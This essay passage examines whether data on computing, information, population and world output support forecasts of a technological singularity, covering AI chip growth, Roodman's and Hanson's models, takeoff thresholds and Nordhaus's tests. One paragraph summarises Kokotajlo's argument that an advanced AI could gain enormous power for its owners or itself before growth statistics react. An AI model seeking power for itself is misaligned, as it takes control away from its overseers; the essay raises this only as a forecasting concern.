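An average over 21 years can hide changes in the growth rate. *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by …* (Hilbert, 2014) splits the record into three periods. These yearly growth rates are for world totals, not capacity per person.

| | 1986–93 | 1993–2000 | 2000–07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-specific computing | 70% | 87% | 101% |
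| General-purpose computing | 47% | 82% | 56% |
| Telecommunication | 8% | 25% | 56% |
| Storage | 29% | 19% | 28% |

Telecommunication looks the most like a quantity heading for a singularity, because its doubling time fell from about nine years to three, and then to a year and a half. Hilbert's breakdown suggests that growth sped up because mobile phones spread around the world in the 1990s, broadband replaced slower connections after 2000, and software compressed the traffic more and more tightly. Each change raised the growth rate while it lasted, but nothing in the data suggests that one made the next come sooner.

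Between 2000 and 2007, the number of storage devices hardly changed, and their average hardware capacity fell as VHS cassettes disappeared. All the growth in how much information they could store came from compression, as digital files replaced analogue recordings. Compression can't sustain that growth indefinitely, because Claude Shannon's information theory shows that any message has a minimum size.

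Growth in total computing also sped up, from roughly 63 per cent a year in the first period to 95 per cent in the last. This was partly because application-specific chips, which grew faster, went from 59 per cent of the total to 97 per cent. Growth in AI companies' combined revenue sped up in the same way when the fastest-growing company came to account for a larger share of that revenue.

### AI computing in 2025 and 2026

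Hilbert and López's series stops in 2007. For recent years, the most useful figures are for AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips the main designers have sold and converts them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is the NVIDIA chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024, and a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many basic operations per second counts as 2.3 H100s. Most estimates could be off by about half in either direction.

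Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chip sales totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. An earlier total of 15 million would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average power consumption, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

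This stock has grown much faster than general-purpose computing did before 2007. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But growth seems to be slowing. The stock tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, a doubling time of nearly nine months.

Sales of new chips suggest the same. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate, just after the launch of ChatGPT, at roughly 6-fold. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will soon grow at about that rate too, because the newest chips make up most of it. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations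 of NVIDIA chips.

Another measure shows faster growth. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates how many requests from AI agents the world's chips could serve at once. This depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as raw speed, and NVIDIA's latest designs improved all three. Even so, the growth will probably slow. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much of this capacity as those sold a year earlier. In a test with a real model, one of the newest chips also reached only about half the capacity this measure predicted.

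AI chips probably run closer to capacity than home computers did in 2007, because owners have little reason to leave scarce chips idle. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process, was growing much faster than the supply of computing to produce them.

Forecasters in China also expect growth to slow. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* describes an industry forecast that the country's AI computing power will grow by 88 per cent in 2026. The forecast's total for 2030 implies growth of about 42 per cent a year after 2026.

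### Why fast growth does not supply a date

A quantity that doubles every 18 months will eventually pass any given size, but its growth curve doesn't show which size matters. Using the curve to set a date for the singularity therefore requires a threshold chosen on other grounds.

The human brain is a popular benchmark for computing capacity. Hilbert and López put the maximum number of nerve impulses in one brain at 10¹⁷ a second. By that standard, the world's general-purpose computers together matched one brain in 1999 and 64 brains in 2007. Nobody noticed when they matched one brain, and there was no particular reason to, because nerve impulses and computer instructions are different.

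Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a threshold of this kind. *Future Studies can have great relevance to economics* explains that he expects machine intelligence to greatly exceed all human brainpower by then. Hilbert and López's figures lead to a similar date. Going from 64 brains to 8 billion takes 27 doublings, or about 40 years at 18 months each, which would be 2047. If matching a brain took a thousand times more computing than they assumed, the date would move to about 2062, or to about 2032 if it took a thousand times less.

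Kurzweil wrote that the advances in computing before 2045 "will not represent the Singularity", because they won't yet have expanded our intelligence profoundly.

### More data without more knowledge

Growth in data is even weaker evidence, because the totals include copies. Hilbert and López did not try to separate new information from duplicates, which they considered very difficult, so a thousand copies of a film count a thousand times. An earlier group at Berkeley tried to exclude copies and concluded that telephone calls made up 97 per cent of the flow of new information, because most conversations are unique, unlike most television.

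Video also dominates totals measured in bytes. Paper's share of the world's stored information fell from 0.33 per cent in 1986 to 0.007 per cent in 2007, although the amount stored on paper more than doubled. Losing every book and journal in 2007 would barely have changed the total.

For the same reason, text from language models adds little to the total volume of information. Global Times reports an official statement that China was using several hundred trillion tokens a day in 2026. At about four bytes each, that is perhaps an exabyte a year, compared with the 65 exabytes people sent by phone and internet in 2007.

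Machine-made files can also increase a total without adding anything people want. Suppose an AI program uploaded as many songs to a music service each day as people did. The number of new songs would double, but if hardly anyone played the program's, listening would barely change.

Neither the number of files nor their popularity measures knowledge. An AI could produce an important proof in a file that few people open.

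Compression doesn't solve the problem, because Shannon's bit measures how unpredictable a message is, not whether it is true or useful. A disk full of random digits can't be compressed, so by this measure it holds more information than the same disk full of encyclopedias.

### Counting discoveries

Scientific papers seem closer to knowledge, and Sandberg notes a sizeable literature on their exponential growth. But researchers can write twice as many papers by putting half as much in each, and machines can write them too.

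Rescher's law, named after the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, holds that the total number of first-rate findings is proportional to the logarithm of everything invested in science so far. If raising the total investment from $1 billion to $10 billion produces ten first-rate findings, the next ten require raising it to $100 billion. When investment grows exponentially, first-rate findings arrive at a constant rate. The number of second-rate findings may still grow as fast as investment.

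Moravec's simplest model has the same form. In it, a fixed number of people without computers add to knowledge at a steady rate, and computer speed rises exponentially with that knowledge. Computer speed could therefore double every 18 months for decades while knowledge grew linearly.

Rescher's law would not rule out a singularity. If investment grew double exponentially, as knowledge does in Kurzweil's model, first-rate findings would grow exponentially. If investment went to infinity at a definite date, its logarithm would too, and so would the number of first-rate findings. But it is hard to decide which findings are first-rate. Historians may need decades to recognise an important result. And if they count something like the ten best discoveries of each decade, the total will rise in a straight line however fast science advances.

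According to Sandberg, Meyer and Vallée argued that many technologies, including manufacturing and typesetting, had improved faster than exponentially, with a series of S-shaped curves adding up to a steeper one. They did not expect this pattern to last. They measured what technology could do, which is easier to quantify than what people know.

Economic theory can't fill the gap, because economists have often assumed a particular pattern of growth when building their models. Sandberg describes a model that rules out any history in which knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time or starts from nothing at a definite date, which leaves only steady exponential growth.

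### Physical limits

Jacob Bekenstein showed that a region of space with radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits of information, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter within a radius of one metre, the limit is around 10⁴³ bits. In 2007, all the world's devices together could store about 2.4 × 10²¹ bits.

Sandberg calls such limits very wide, and they won't constrain anything engineers build soon. But if the world's storage doubled every 40 months, it would reach the one-kilogram limit in about 245 years and 10⁹⁰ bits, an estimate for the whole observable universe, in about 760 years. Moving into space would not help for long, since the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Steady exponential growth must therefore also end, even though it would never reach infinity in a finite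 time.

The growth of knowledge might also slow because the universe contains only a finite number of useful facts, K. Knowledge X might then follow the equation dX/dt = g(K − X)X, where g is a constant. Growth would be nearly exponential at first, fastest when people know half of these facts, and progressively slower after that. The halfway point would be the natural candidate for a singularity, as in Modis's definition, but nobody could identify it without knowing K.

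### Which measure could be a test

The amount of data stored or transmitted is a poor test under any definition of the singularity, because most of it is video and copies. Under Kurzweil's model, knowledge would be the right quantity to measure, but there is no reliable way to count it. Counting how many problems are solved from a list of unsolved ones, fixed in advance, would avoid some of these difficulties, but it would mostly test intelligence.

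Computing, the remaining measure, is useful only for testing whether change is accelerating. If the singularity means accelerating change, the doubling time of the world's computing power should keep shrinking. Raw AI computing does not currently show this pattern, because its doubling time has risen from about seven months to nearly nine. The measure based on AI agents grew faster, but a single year's growth can't show acceleration.

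Limits on spending may keep computing from passing the test for long. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of gross world product. OpenAI, one of the fastest-growing users, has recently increased its computing power about fourfold a year. Epoch AI calculates that for the world's total to grow that fast, spending would have to more than double every year, even with chips getting cheaper. Seven doublings from 1 per cent would take spending above gross world product, unless production began to grow much faster.

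## Measuring the growth of production

Production has sped up before. McDonald, in *The scary, scary singularity*, dates the doublings of world output since 1600 roughly as follows.

| Output had doubled again by about | Time taken |
|---|---|
| 1810 | 210 years |
| 1880 | 70 years |
| 1915 | 40 years |
| 1950 | 35 years |
| mid-1960s | 15 years |
| 1985 | 20 years |
| 2005 | 20 years |

Anyone who saw this record in 1965 could reasonably have expected the next doubling to take less than 15 years. It took about 20, as did the one after it, and the doubling that began around 2005 was still not quite complete in the summer of 2026. So anyone who forecasts a production singularity has to explain why growth sped up for so long and why it then stopped speeding up.

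### Estimating output before anyone recorded it

For most of history, gross world product is an estimate of population multiplied by an estimate of income per person. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) starts its series in 10,000 BCE, with 4 million people producing $400 each, or $1.6 billion a year. The $400, in 1990 prices, is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Most people lived barely above that level until about 1800, so the early figures depend mainly on population. The series ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

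Historians can estimate population from Roman and Chinese censuses back to about 200 BCE, but for earlier periods they rely on archaeology and anthropology. One database that Roodman uses gives a possible error in world population of 1 per cent for 2000, 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BCE. Published estimates rarely differ by more than about 30 per cent, but their authors often copied or adjusted one another's figures, which makes the agreement less reassuring. The economic historian Brad De Long warns in a paper hosted by Equitable Growth that agreement between such estimates does not make them correct.

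Some of the errors are easy to spot. Roodman filled gaps in the pre-1500 income figures by assuming that income rose and fell with population. In his series, income per person therefore drops from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer. The older figures can be much worse. One widely used estimate puts the population in the distant past at half a million, but when Roodman multiplied the inputs given in the source article, he got 9.65 million.

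Economists also disagree about how to count improvements in products. De Long added a fourfold increase to growth between 1800 and 2000, about 0.7 percentage points a year, because ordinary statistics miss much of the gain from new and improved goods. Roodman leaves this adjustment out because products also improved before 1800 and he can't measure by how much. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also leaves it out.

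These errors cast little doubt on the long-run acceleration. If output had doubled every 20 years since the year 1, it would have grown by a factor of about 10³⁰, which is larger than any plausible error in estimates of the Roman Empire's population. The errors matter much more for deciding whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps.

### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster's population curve, which reached infinity on 13 November 2026, is the best-known example of smooth acceleration. Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming* that the curve rested on 24 population estimates from the year 0 to 1958. Its growth rate is roughly proportional to the population, so each doubling takes half the time left before the final date. In 1960, with 66 years left, the next doubling would take 33 years and the one after that 16 or 17.

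The economist Michael Kremer later gave a reason why population might behave like this. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, begins with the fact that an idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, and technology will improve twice as fast. In symbols, with technology A, population p and a constant g for each person's inventiveness:

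(dA/dt)/A = gp

Kremer then assumes, following Malthus, that better technology leads to more people instead of richer people. Because the amount of land is fixed, output rises less than proportionally with the number of workers. If output is Ap^α, income per person stays at subsistence only when p is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α at two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. Combining the two steps gives

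dp/dt = [g/(1 − α)]p²

This is the growth equation with a returns exponent of 2, and it has a finite-time singularity.

Kremer tested the model on 37 population estimates going back a million years. Population growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, because anything else that rose steadily through history would also correlate with population. In a better test, he compared societies that had no technological contact with one another, and found that those that started with more people had faster technological change.

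### Why the curve broke

According to Roodman's essay *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), world population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Kremer's fuller model explains the fall without relying on famine or a shortage of land. People can have only so many children, so once technology improves quickly enough, population can't keep up and incomes rise. Richer parents raise more children when incomes are low but fewer when incomes are high, partly because higher wages make time away from work more expensive.

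A larger population still produces more ideas, but higher output no longer leads to a larger population. In Sandberg's summary, Heylighen interprets this change as a shift towards investing more in each child, which he thinks makes technology a more important source of growth than population growth. So far, better-educated children have helped to keep output growing but have not restored the earlier acceleration. McDonald quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's explanation that "tractors can't invent things". An AI that could do research would be different, because a richer economy could add researchers by building more computers.

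Someone who tracked only the total population would have noticed the break about 30 years later than someone who tracked the growth rate. The total was already above von Foerster's curve when growth peaked, and Willms notes that it was still above the curve in 1994. *End of the world in 2026* estimates that it fell below the curve around 2000. When von Foerster's date arrived last month, a little over 8 billion people were alive.

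### Roodman's fit to the whole record

Roodman applied the idea of smooth acceleration to output, which he considers a better guide than population to how much people can innovate. In his model, the growth rate depends on output Y raised to a power B, plus random shocks such as plagues and wars. The returns exponent is 1 + B, so any B above 0 leads to a finite-time singularity. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, which means that every doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent.

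Roodman used the fitted model to simulate 10,000 alternative histories from 10,000 BCE. The historical record stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When the simulations start from 2019, the median one reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹ if the model is right, but he does not believe it is.

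Roodman's result is not very sensitive to errors in the old data. Scaling the earliest figures up or down by a factor of 2.7, and later ones by less, moves the median date only to 2043 or 2050. Other choices matter more. Adding prehistoric data and yearly figures since 1950 moves it to 2060, and using De Long's series, which ends in 2000, moves it to 2022, which has already passed. When Roodman fitted the model to output per person, the typical simulated history exploded by 6600 BCE, so the model works at best for total output.

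Roodman's model fits the past two centuries poorly. In 1820, output was higher than in about 95 per cent of the histories he simulated from data up to 1700, and it was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913. Since 1990, it has been surprisingly low. The smooth curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which implies about $135 trillion in 2026. If output has grown by 3 per cent a year since 2019, it is now only about $90 trillion. One slow decade would mean little in a record of 12,000 years, but the shortfall has lasted for several decades and is still growing.

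Roodman takes the infinity as a sign of instability, not as a forecast. Like Ord, he expects delays in the feedback to prevent a literal infinity. The feedback that speeds up growth can also lead to a crash. In another of his simulations, where economic activity used up natural resources, output began to explode as before, but resources then ran down and production collapsed almost to zero.

### Hanson's three periods

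The economist Robin Hanson interprets the history of production as a series of long periods, each with its own steady growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted three such periods to two million years of estimated output.

| Period | Became dominant | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | – |
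| Farming | about 4900 BCE | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | about 2020 | 6.3 years | 144 times |

On this account, a new way of producing things starts small and grows quickly inside the old economy. Total output hardly changes until the new part is large, and then the whole economy grows at the new rate. For example, farmers had been multiplying for several thousand years before farming overtook hunting. The new method may work only once the economy has reached a certain size or density, which would explain why it didn't appear earlier.

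World output has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson explains that industry is replacing farming very gradually, so the doubling time of about 15 years he observed around 2000 mixed the old rate with the new one. His equations imply that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but in Roodman's series it only doubled. Hanson used De Long's figures, which probably include the allowance for better goods. Adding the same allowance after 2000 would raise the actual growth to about 2.3-fold, still less than his equations imply. A doubling time of 6.3 years therefore looks too short, at least for now.

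### What another jump would bring

The last two speed-ups shortened the doubling time of output by factors of 246 and 144. Another speed-up of either size would cut it from 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, to about 9 or 16 days. Even at the slower of these rates, output would grow about 7 million-fold in a year.

This extrapolation rests on two jumps. Hanson adds a third by counting the growth of animal brains before humans existed, which gives a next doubling time of about 15 days, but brain size is not a measure of output. The estimate also depends on how he joins the periods. His other model, which adds four exponential curves, fits nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7, and gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to 4 years. The method is even worse at predicting when the next jump will happen, since one way of applying it puts the jump in 1976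 or 1996.

J. Storrs Hall, in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, objects that equal jumps would eventually lead to infinite growth, because each period would be much shorter than the last. He assumes instead that the jumps shrink. Farming sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold, so if each jump is a quarter the size of the one before, the next will be about 15-fold, cutting a doubling time of 15 years to one year.

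Storrs Hall calls his guess of one year "a shot in the dark", though he likes that it is close to the doubling time of computing. He gets a 60-fold jump by comparing 909 years with the observed doubling time of 15 years, whereas Hanson gets 144 by using the fitted 6.3 years. If the jumps shrink from 246 to 144, the next is about 84, and the new doubling time is 27 days. So the choice between 15 years and 6.3 matters more than the assumption that jumps shrink.

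### Smooth acceleration or jumps

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel disputes the claim that the growth rate was roughly proportional to output for most of history. Roodman replied in the comments that the growth rate needn't be exactly proportional to output, because any B above 0 sends output to infinity. But he accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that these may all be over. The data are too poor to show whether growth was already speeding up before the Industrial Revolution.

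World totals can also make sudden changes look smooth. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that countries moved to industrial growth at different times, so the world's growth rate rose gradually. In the United States, which industrialised early, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration. Much of the smooth acceleration in world output since then could come from more countries industrialising, a process that ends once they all have.

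Another group of economists doubts that growth is even exponential. They study total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, find that productivity rises by similar amounts each year, not by similar percentages. If it goes from 100 to 102 to 104, for example, its percentage growth rate is slowly falling. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that the yearly increases became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. This is closer to Hanson's view than to Roodman's, because the rate of progress changes only occasionally. Between those changes, however, productivity grows linearly instead of exponentially.

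Extreme growth is still possible on Hanson's view. Roodman notes that if output doubled in days during the next growth period, the period after it might begin within days and have output doubling in seconds. On either view, the shape of past growth alone is weak evidence for a production singularity, because neither curve has a good record over the past few decades. The case is much stronger if AI can restore the link from more output to more researchers.

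### Where to draw the line

People who want to test for a production singularity have proposed several thresholds.

| Threshold | What it means | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth above 30 per cent a year | Output doubles in about 2.6 years | It is about ten times the present rate, so no ordinary boom would reach it |
| Output doubles in one year | Growth of 100 per cent | It is easy to understand and would be a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution |
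| Output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one | About 19 per cent a year for four years, then 100 per cent | It tests whether the change comes gradually enough for people to respond |

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) uses the 30 per cent threshold to define explosive growth. Davidson's employer, Open Philanthropy, used a similar range of 20 to 30 per cent to define transformative AI. Output should also have to pass its previous peak before the growth counts. Otherwise, if a disaster cut world output by a quarter and the economy recovered fully the next year, that year's growth of 33 per cent would meet the threshold.

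Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the four-year test in 2018 to distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one. It does not define when the singularity arrives. Someone who expects a fast takeoff would predict that the four-year doubling will not come first. The test is useful because people with very different forecasts can agree in advance on what would show them wrong.

An economy can meet one of these thresholds without meeting another. Suppose an automated sector starts at 0.1 per cent of world output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent a year.

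| Year | Automated share of output | Growth of total output over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| 7 | 9% | 12% |
| 9 | 28% | 30% |
| 10 | 43% | 45% |
| 12 | 74% | 75% |

Growth reaches 30 per cent in year 9, and output completes a four-year doubling soon after year 10. But total output never quite doubles in a single year, because part of the economy is always growing slowly. Someone using the one-year threshold would say the singularity had not happened, even though output in year 12 is more than five times its starting level.

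Christiano gave a similar example in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay. He thought an automated sector that doubled every one to two years might add about 5 percentage points to growth by the time it made up a tenth of the economy. He still considered a fast takeoff unlikely on those numbers, because the whole economy's growth would speed up over several years.

### Output in late 2026

World output is growing by about 3 per cent a year, far below every threshold and slower than in the 1960s. McDonald, who worries that a singularity may be close, agrees that AI has not yet sped up world economic growth.

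Building data centres adds to output directly, but too little to reach any of the thresholds. Spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026 is about 1 per cent of gross world product. Even if all of it were extra output, the total would be about 1 per cent higher, much less than 30 per cent growth year after year.

Building data centres is also weak evidence of a production singularity, because a country could get the same boost to production by building railways. It would be more significant if the finished data centres let people produce more with the same labour and equipment.

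### What the statistics miss

Statisticians measure output by adding up what people pay and correcting for changes in prices, so a free service contributes very little, however useful it is. Suppose people spend $100 million a year on human translators, then switch to a free AI program. Unless statisticians treat the program as the same product at a lower price, they will record a fall in translation output, even though people have as many translations as before and $100 million to spend on something else.

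When goods become much cheaper, they usually make up a smaller share of spending, so further improvements in them add less to measured growth. If computing became a million times cheaper and haircuts didn't, a large part of measured growth would depend on haircuts.

These gaps could hide a good deal of progress, but probably not a production singularity. De Long's correction for the past two centuries is about 0.7 percentage points a year. To make 30 per cent growth look like 3 per cent, the statistics would have to understate growth by nearly 40 times that amount. Free AI services might be harder to measure than anything in De Long's data, but an economy that doubled every few years would also need far more energy, buildings and machines, which are easier to count.

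The definition of output could also change. Roodman suggests that if AIs were keeping the accounts in a century, they might count the welfare of artificial minds. Gross world product could then rise enormously without people having more than before.

### Whether output would give a warning

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that output is a poor warning sign even if statisticians measure it perfectly. He thought people preparing for advanced AI should care most about the moment after which they can no longer change the outcome, which could come while growth still looked normal. An AI that was very good at hacking, persuasion or AI research might give its owners, or itself, enormous power before most businesses used it. A laboratory might also keep its best system for its own research instead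 of selling access.

Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff is the main reply. Before anyone builds an AI that powerful, someone will probably build a slightly weaker one, and people will use it profitably. Output growth should therefore speed up before the most dangerous systems arrive.

The reply is persuasive if AI improves over years, but much less so if it improves over weeks. Businesses need time to buy a new system, reorganise around it and get permission to use it. In the automated-sector example, total growth was still below 6 per cent in year 5, although the sector had grown 32-fold. Kokotajlo seems right that a rise in output could come too late to serve as a warning.

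Hanson's account suggests looking for the fast-growing part of the economy while it is still small. One candidate is the leading AI companies, whose combined revenue has been growing several-fold a year. But revenue includes only what customers pay for, so it would still leave out a laboratory that used its best model only to build the next one.

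## Working out how far intelligence raises production

A laboratory could keep a brilliant AI for its own research while the world economy grew at its usual 3 per cent a year. If the laboratory then let everyone use the AI, the effect on output would depend on what else production needs. For example, an AI that designs perfect houses does little for a town short of bricklayers unless it can also run bricklaying machines.

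### Substitutability

Economists measure substitutability, or how easily one input to production can replace another, by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 2 per cent more of it per worker, σ is 2. If they use only 0.5 per cent more, σ is 0.5. When σ is below 1, extra computing soon adds little to output without more labour.

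Suppose an economy has two inputs with equal weights, computing C and everything else L, and both start at 1. The standard formula for output is

Y = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If computing rises 100-fold while L stays fixed, the effect on output depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 2. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L, and output is 10. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and output is (5 + 0.5)², or about 30.

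| Increase in computing | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

The second hundredfold increase in computing raises output by 1 per cent in one economy and 84-fold in another. The effect also depends on the weights. If computing had a weight of 2 per cent instead of 50, and σ were 0.5, unlimited computing would make the economy only about 2 per cent richer.

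Substitutability also determines how income is divided. In a competitive market, the hundredfold increase would cut computing's share of income from half to 1 per cent if σ is 0.5, but raise it to 91 per cent if σ is 2. Economists can therefore use statistics that governments already collect to look for signs of an approaching explosion.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, studied how far information capital, such as computers and software, could raise growth in the United States. He defined the singularity as economic growth above 20 per cent a year. In his model, labour grows slowly or not at all, while information capital improves at a steady rate. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour, is below 1, labour eventually limits growth. If σ is above 1, the economy increasingly consists of information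 capital producing more information capital, and growth rises without limit.

In one simulation, σ was 1.25 and technology improved by 10 per cent a year. Growth exceeded the chart's range after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were rising by 200 per cent a year, even though workers' share of output was shrinking towards zero.

The machines in Nordhaus's model do not invent anything. The 10 per cent is an assumption, and human engineers could supply it indefinitely, so his singularity does not require an AI that builds its successor.

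He ran six tests, mostly on data up to about 2015.

| What he measured | What an approaching singularity would do to it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutability of capital for labour | Put it above 1 | Ambiguous: it was close to 1 |
| Productivity growth | Speed it up | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 per cent a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income | Push it towards 100 per cent | Positive: it had risen by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 |
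| Capital per unit of output | Raise it ever faster | Negative: it had fallen slowly |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Push it towards 100 per cent | Positive: it was rising, but from a low level |
| Productivity outside information technology | Speed it up, if the statistics were missing improvements in computers | Negative |

Only two tests were positive, and Nordhaus considered both weak. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. If the recent trend continued, capital's share would reach that level in about 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital implied a date more than a century away.

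These projections assume that future machines will replace workers about as easily as past ones did. But Nordhaus estimated σ from decades when computers could do few jobs from start to finish. An AI that could do most jobs would raise σ and change the trends he projected. His tests are therefore good evidence that an economic singularity had not begun by 2015, but much weaker evidence that it was a century away.

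He also tested whether consumers drive growth by spending more on whatever is getting cheaper. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, consumers shifted their spending slightly away from what was getting cheaper, which slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates Nordhaus's indicators every month. On 1 July 2026 it reported "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The lab also cautions that even if all its indicators pointed to a takeoff, they would not prove that one was coming.

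Productivity growth may have picked up since Nordhaus wrote. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that American productivity rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade. He inferred this partly from revised figures showing that the economy kept growing while adding only 181,000 jobs. The estimate covers a single year, and Nordhaus warns that productivity can speed up for many reasons. Even if AI caused the whole increase of 1.3 percentage points, that would be far short of 20 per cent growth.

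### Kurzweil's productivity puzzle

Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. If faster information technology automatically sped up economic growth, the effect had plenty of time to appear.

Kurzweil has admitted that this is a problem. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from the American think tank FAI, quotes his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, which calls the slowdown in measured productivity growth since the 1990s "one of the great economic mysteries of the past decade". In 2001 he had argued that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year. The essay finds that growth exceeded that rate in only two years between 2002 and 2024, one during a housing bubble and the other in the recovery from the pandemic.

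Kurzweil argues that the statistics miss most of the value of digital products. In 1963, MIT paid $3.1 million for a computer he used as a student. A phone with hundreds of thousands of times the power now adds a few hundred dollars to measured output. He also valued free services by the time people spend on them. In 2020, American adults who used social media spent an average of 35 minutes a day on Facebook, which at the minimum wage comes to $287 billion a year. His estimate for all social media was more than $1 trillion.

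A trillion dollars was about 5 per cent of American output that year. If it had built up over 15 years, it would have added roughly a third of a percentage point to annual growth, which is significant but far from an explosion. The figure is probably too high, because it treats every minute online as worth a minute's pay. Nordhaus's sixth test is also a partial answer to Kurzweil, although it would not detect free entertainment at home. If businesses were using much better computers than the statistics recorded, productivity should have surged in the industries that bought them, and it didn't.

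FAI suggests a simpler explanation, which is that people benefit less from each further improvement in computing. A phone that is ten times faster is not ten times as useful to someone who mostly sends messages.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose model of research supplied the returns exponent, argues that bottlenecks he calls weak links limit how far intelligence raises production. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, he points out that each of us has access to 100 million times as many transistors as people did in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can do some kinds of mathematics almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate. He thinks that automating intelligence may well speed up growth, but that the large gains will come only when machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

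To see why the last tasks matter so much, suppose an economy needs 100 equally important tasks, σ is 0.5, and AI can do some of the tasks in unlimited quantities.

| Tasks AI can do | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99 | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Automating the first half of the tasks at most quadruples output, whereas going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by at least ten. The last column is too optimistic for any short period, since a translator can't become a surgeon in a month. But it shows that weak links depend on people as well as machines, because an economy that quickly retrains its workers gets much more output from the same AI.

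In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Tonetti fitted a model of this kind to American history and found that machines' productivity at a given task had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from workers to machines, which improve faster. They estimate that automation accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

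Their forecasts vary widely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a result in which AI raises output by only 4 per cent by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, every task improves as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by then, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Much of this disagreement is about when AI will be able to do which tasks. Someone who accepts the theory of weak links can still expect explosive growth if they think few weak links will remain.

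### Three loops and three explosions

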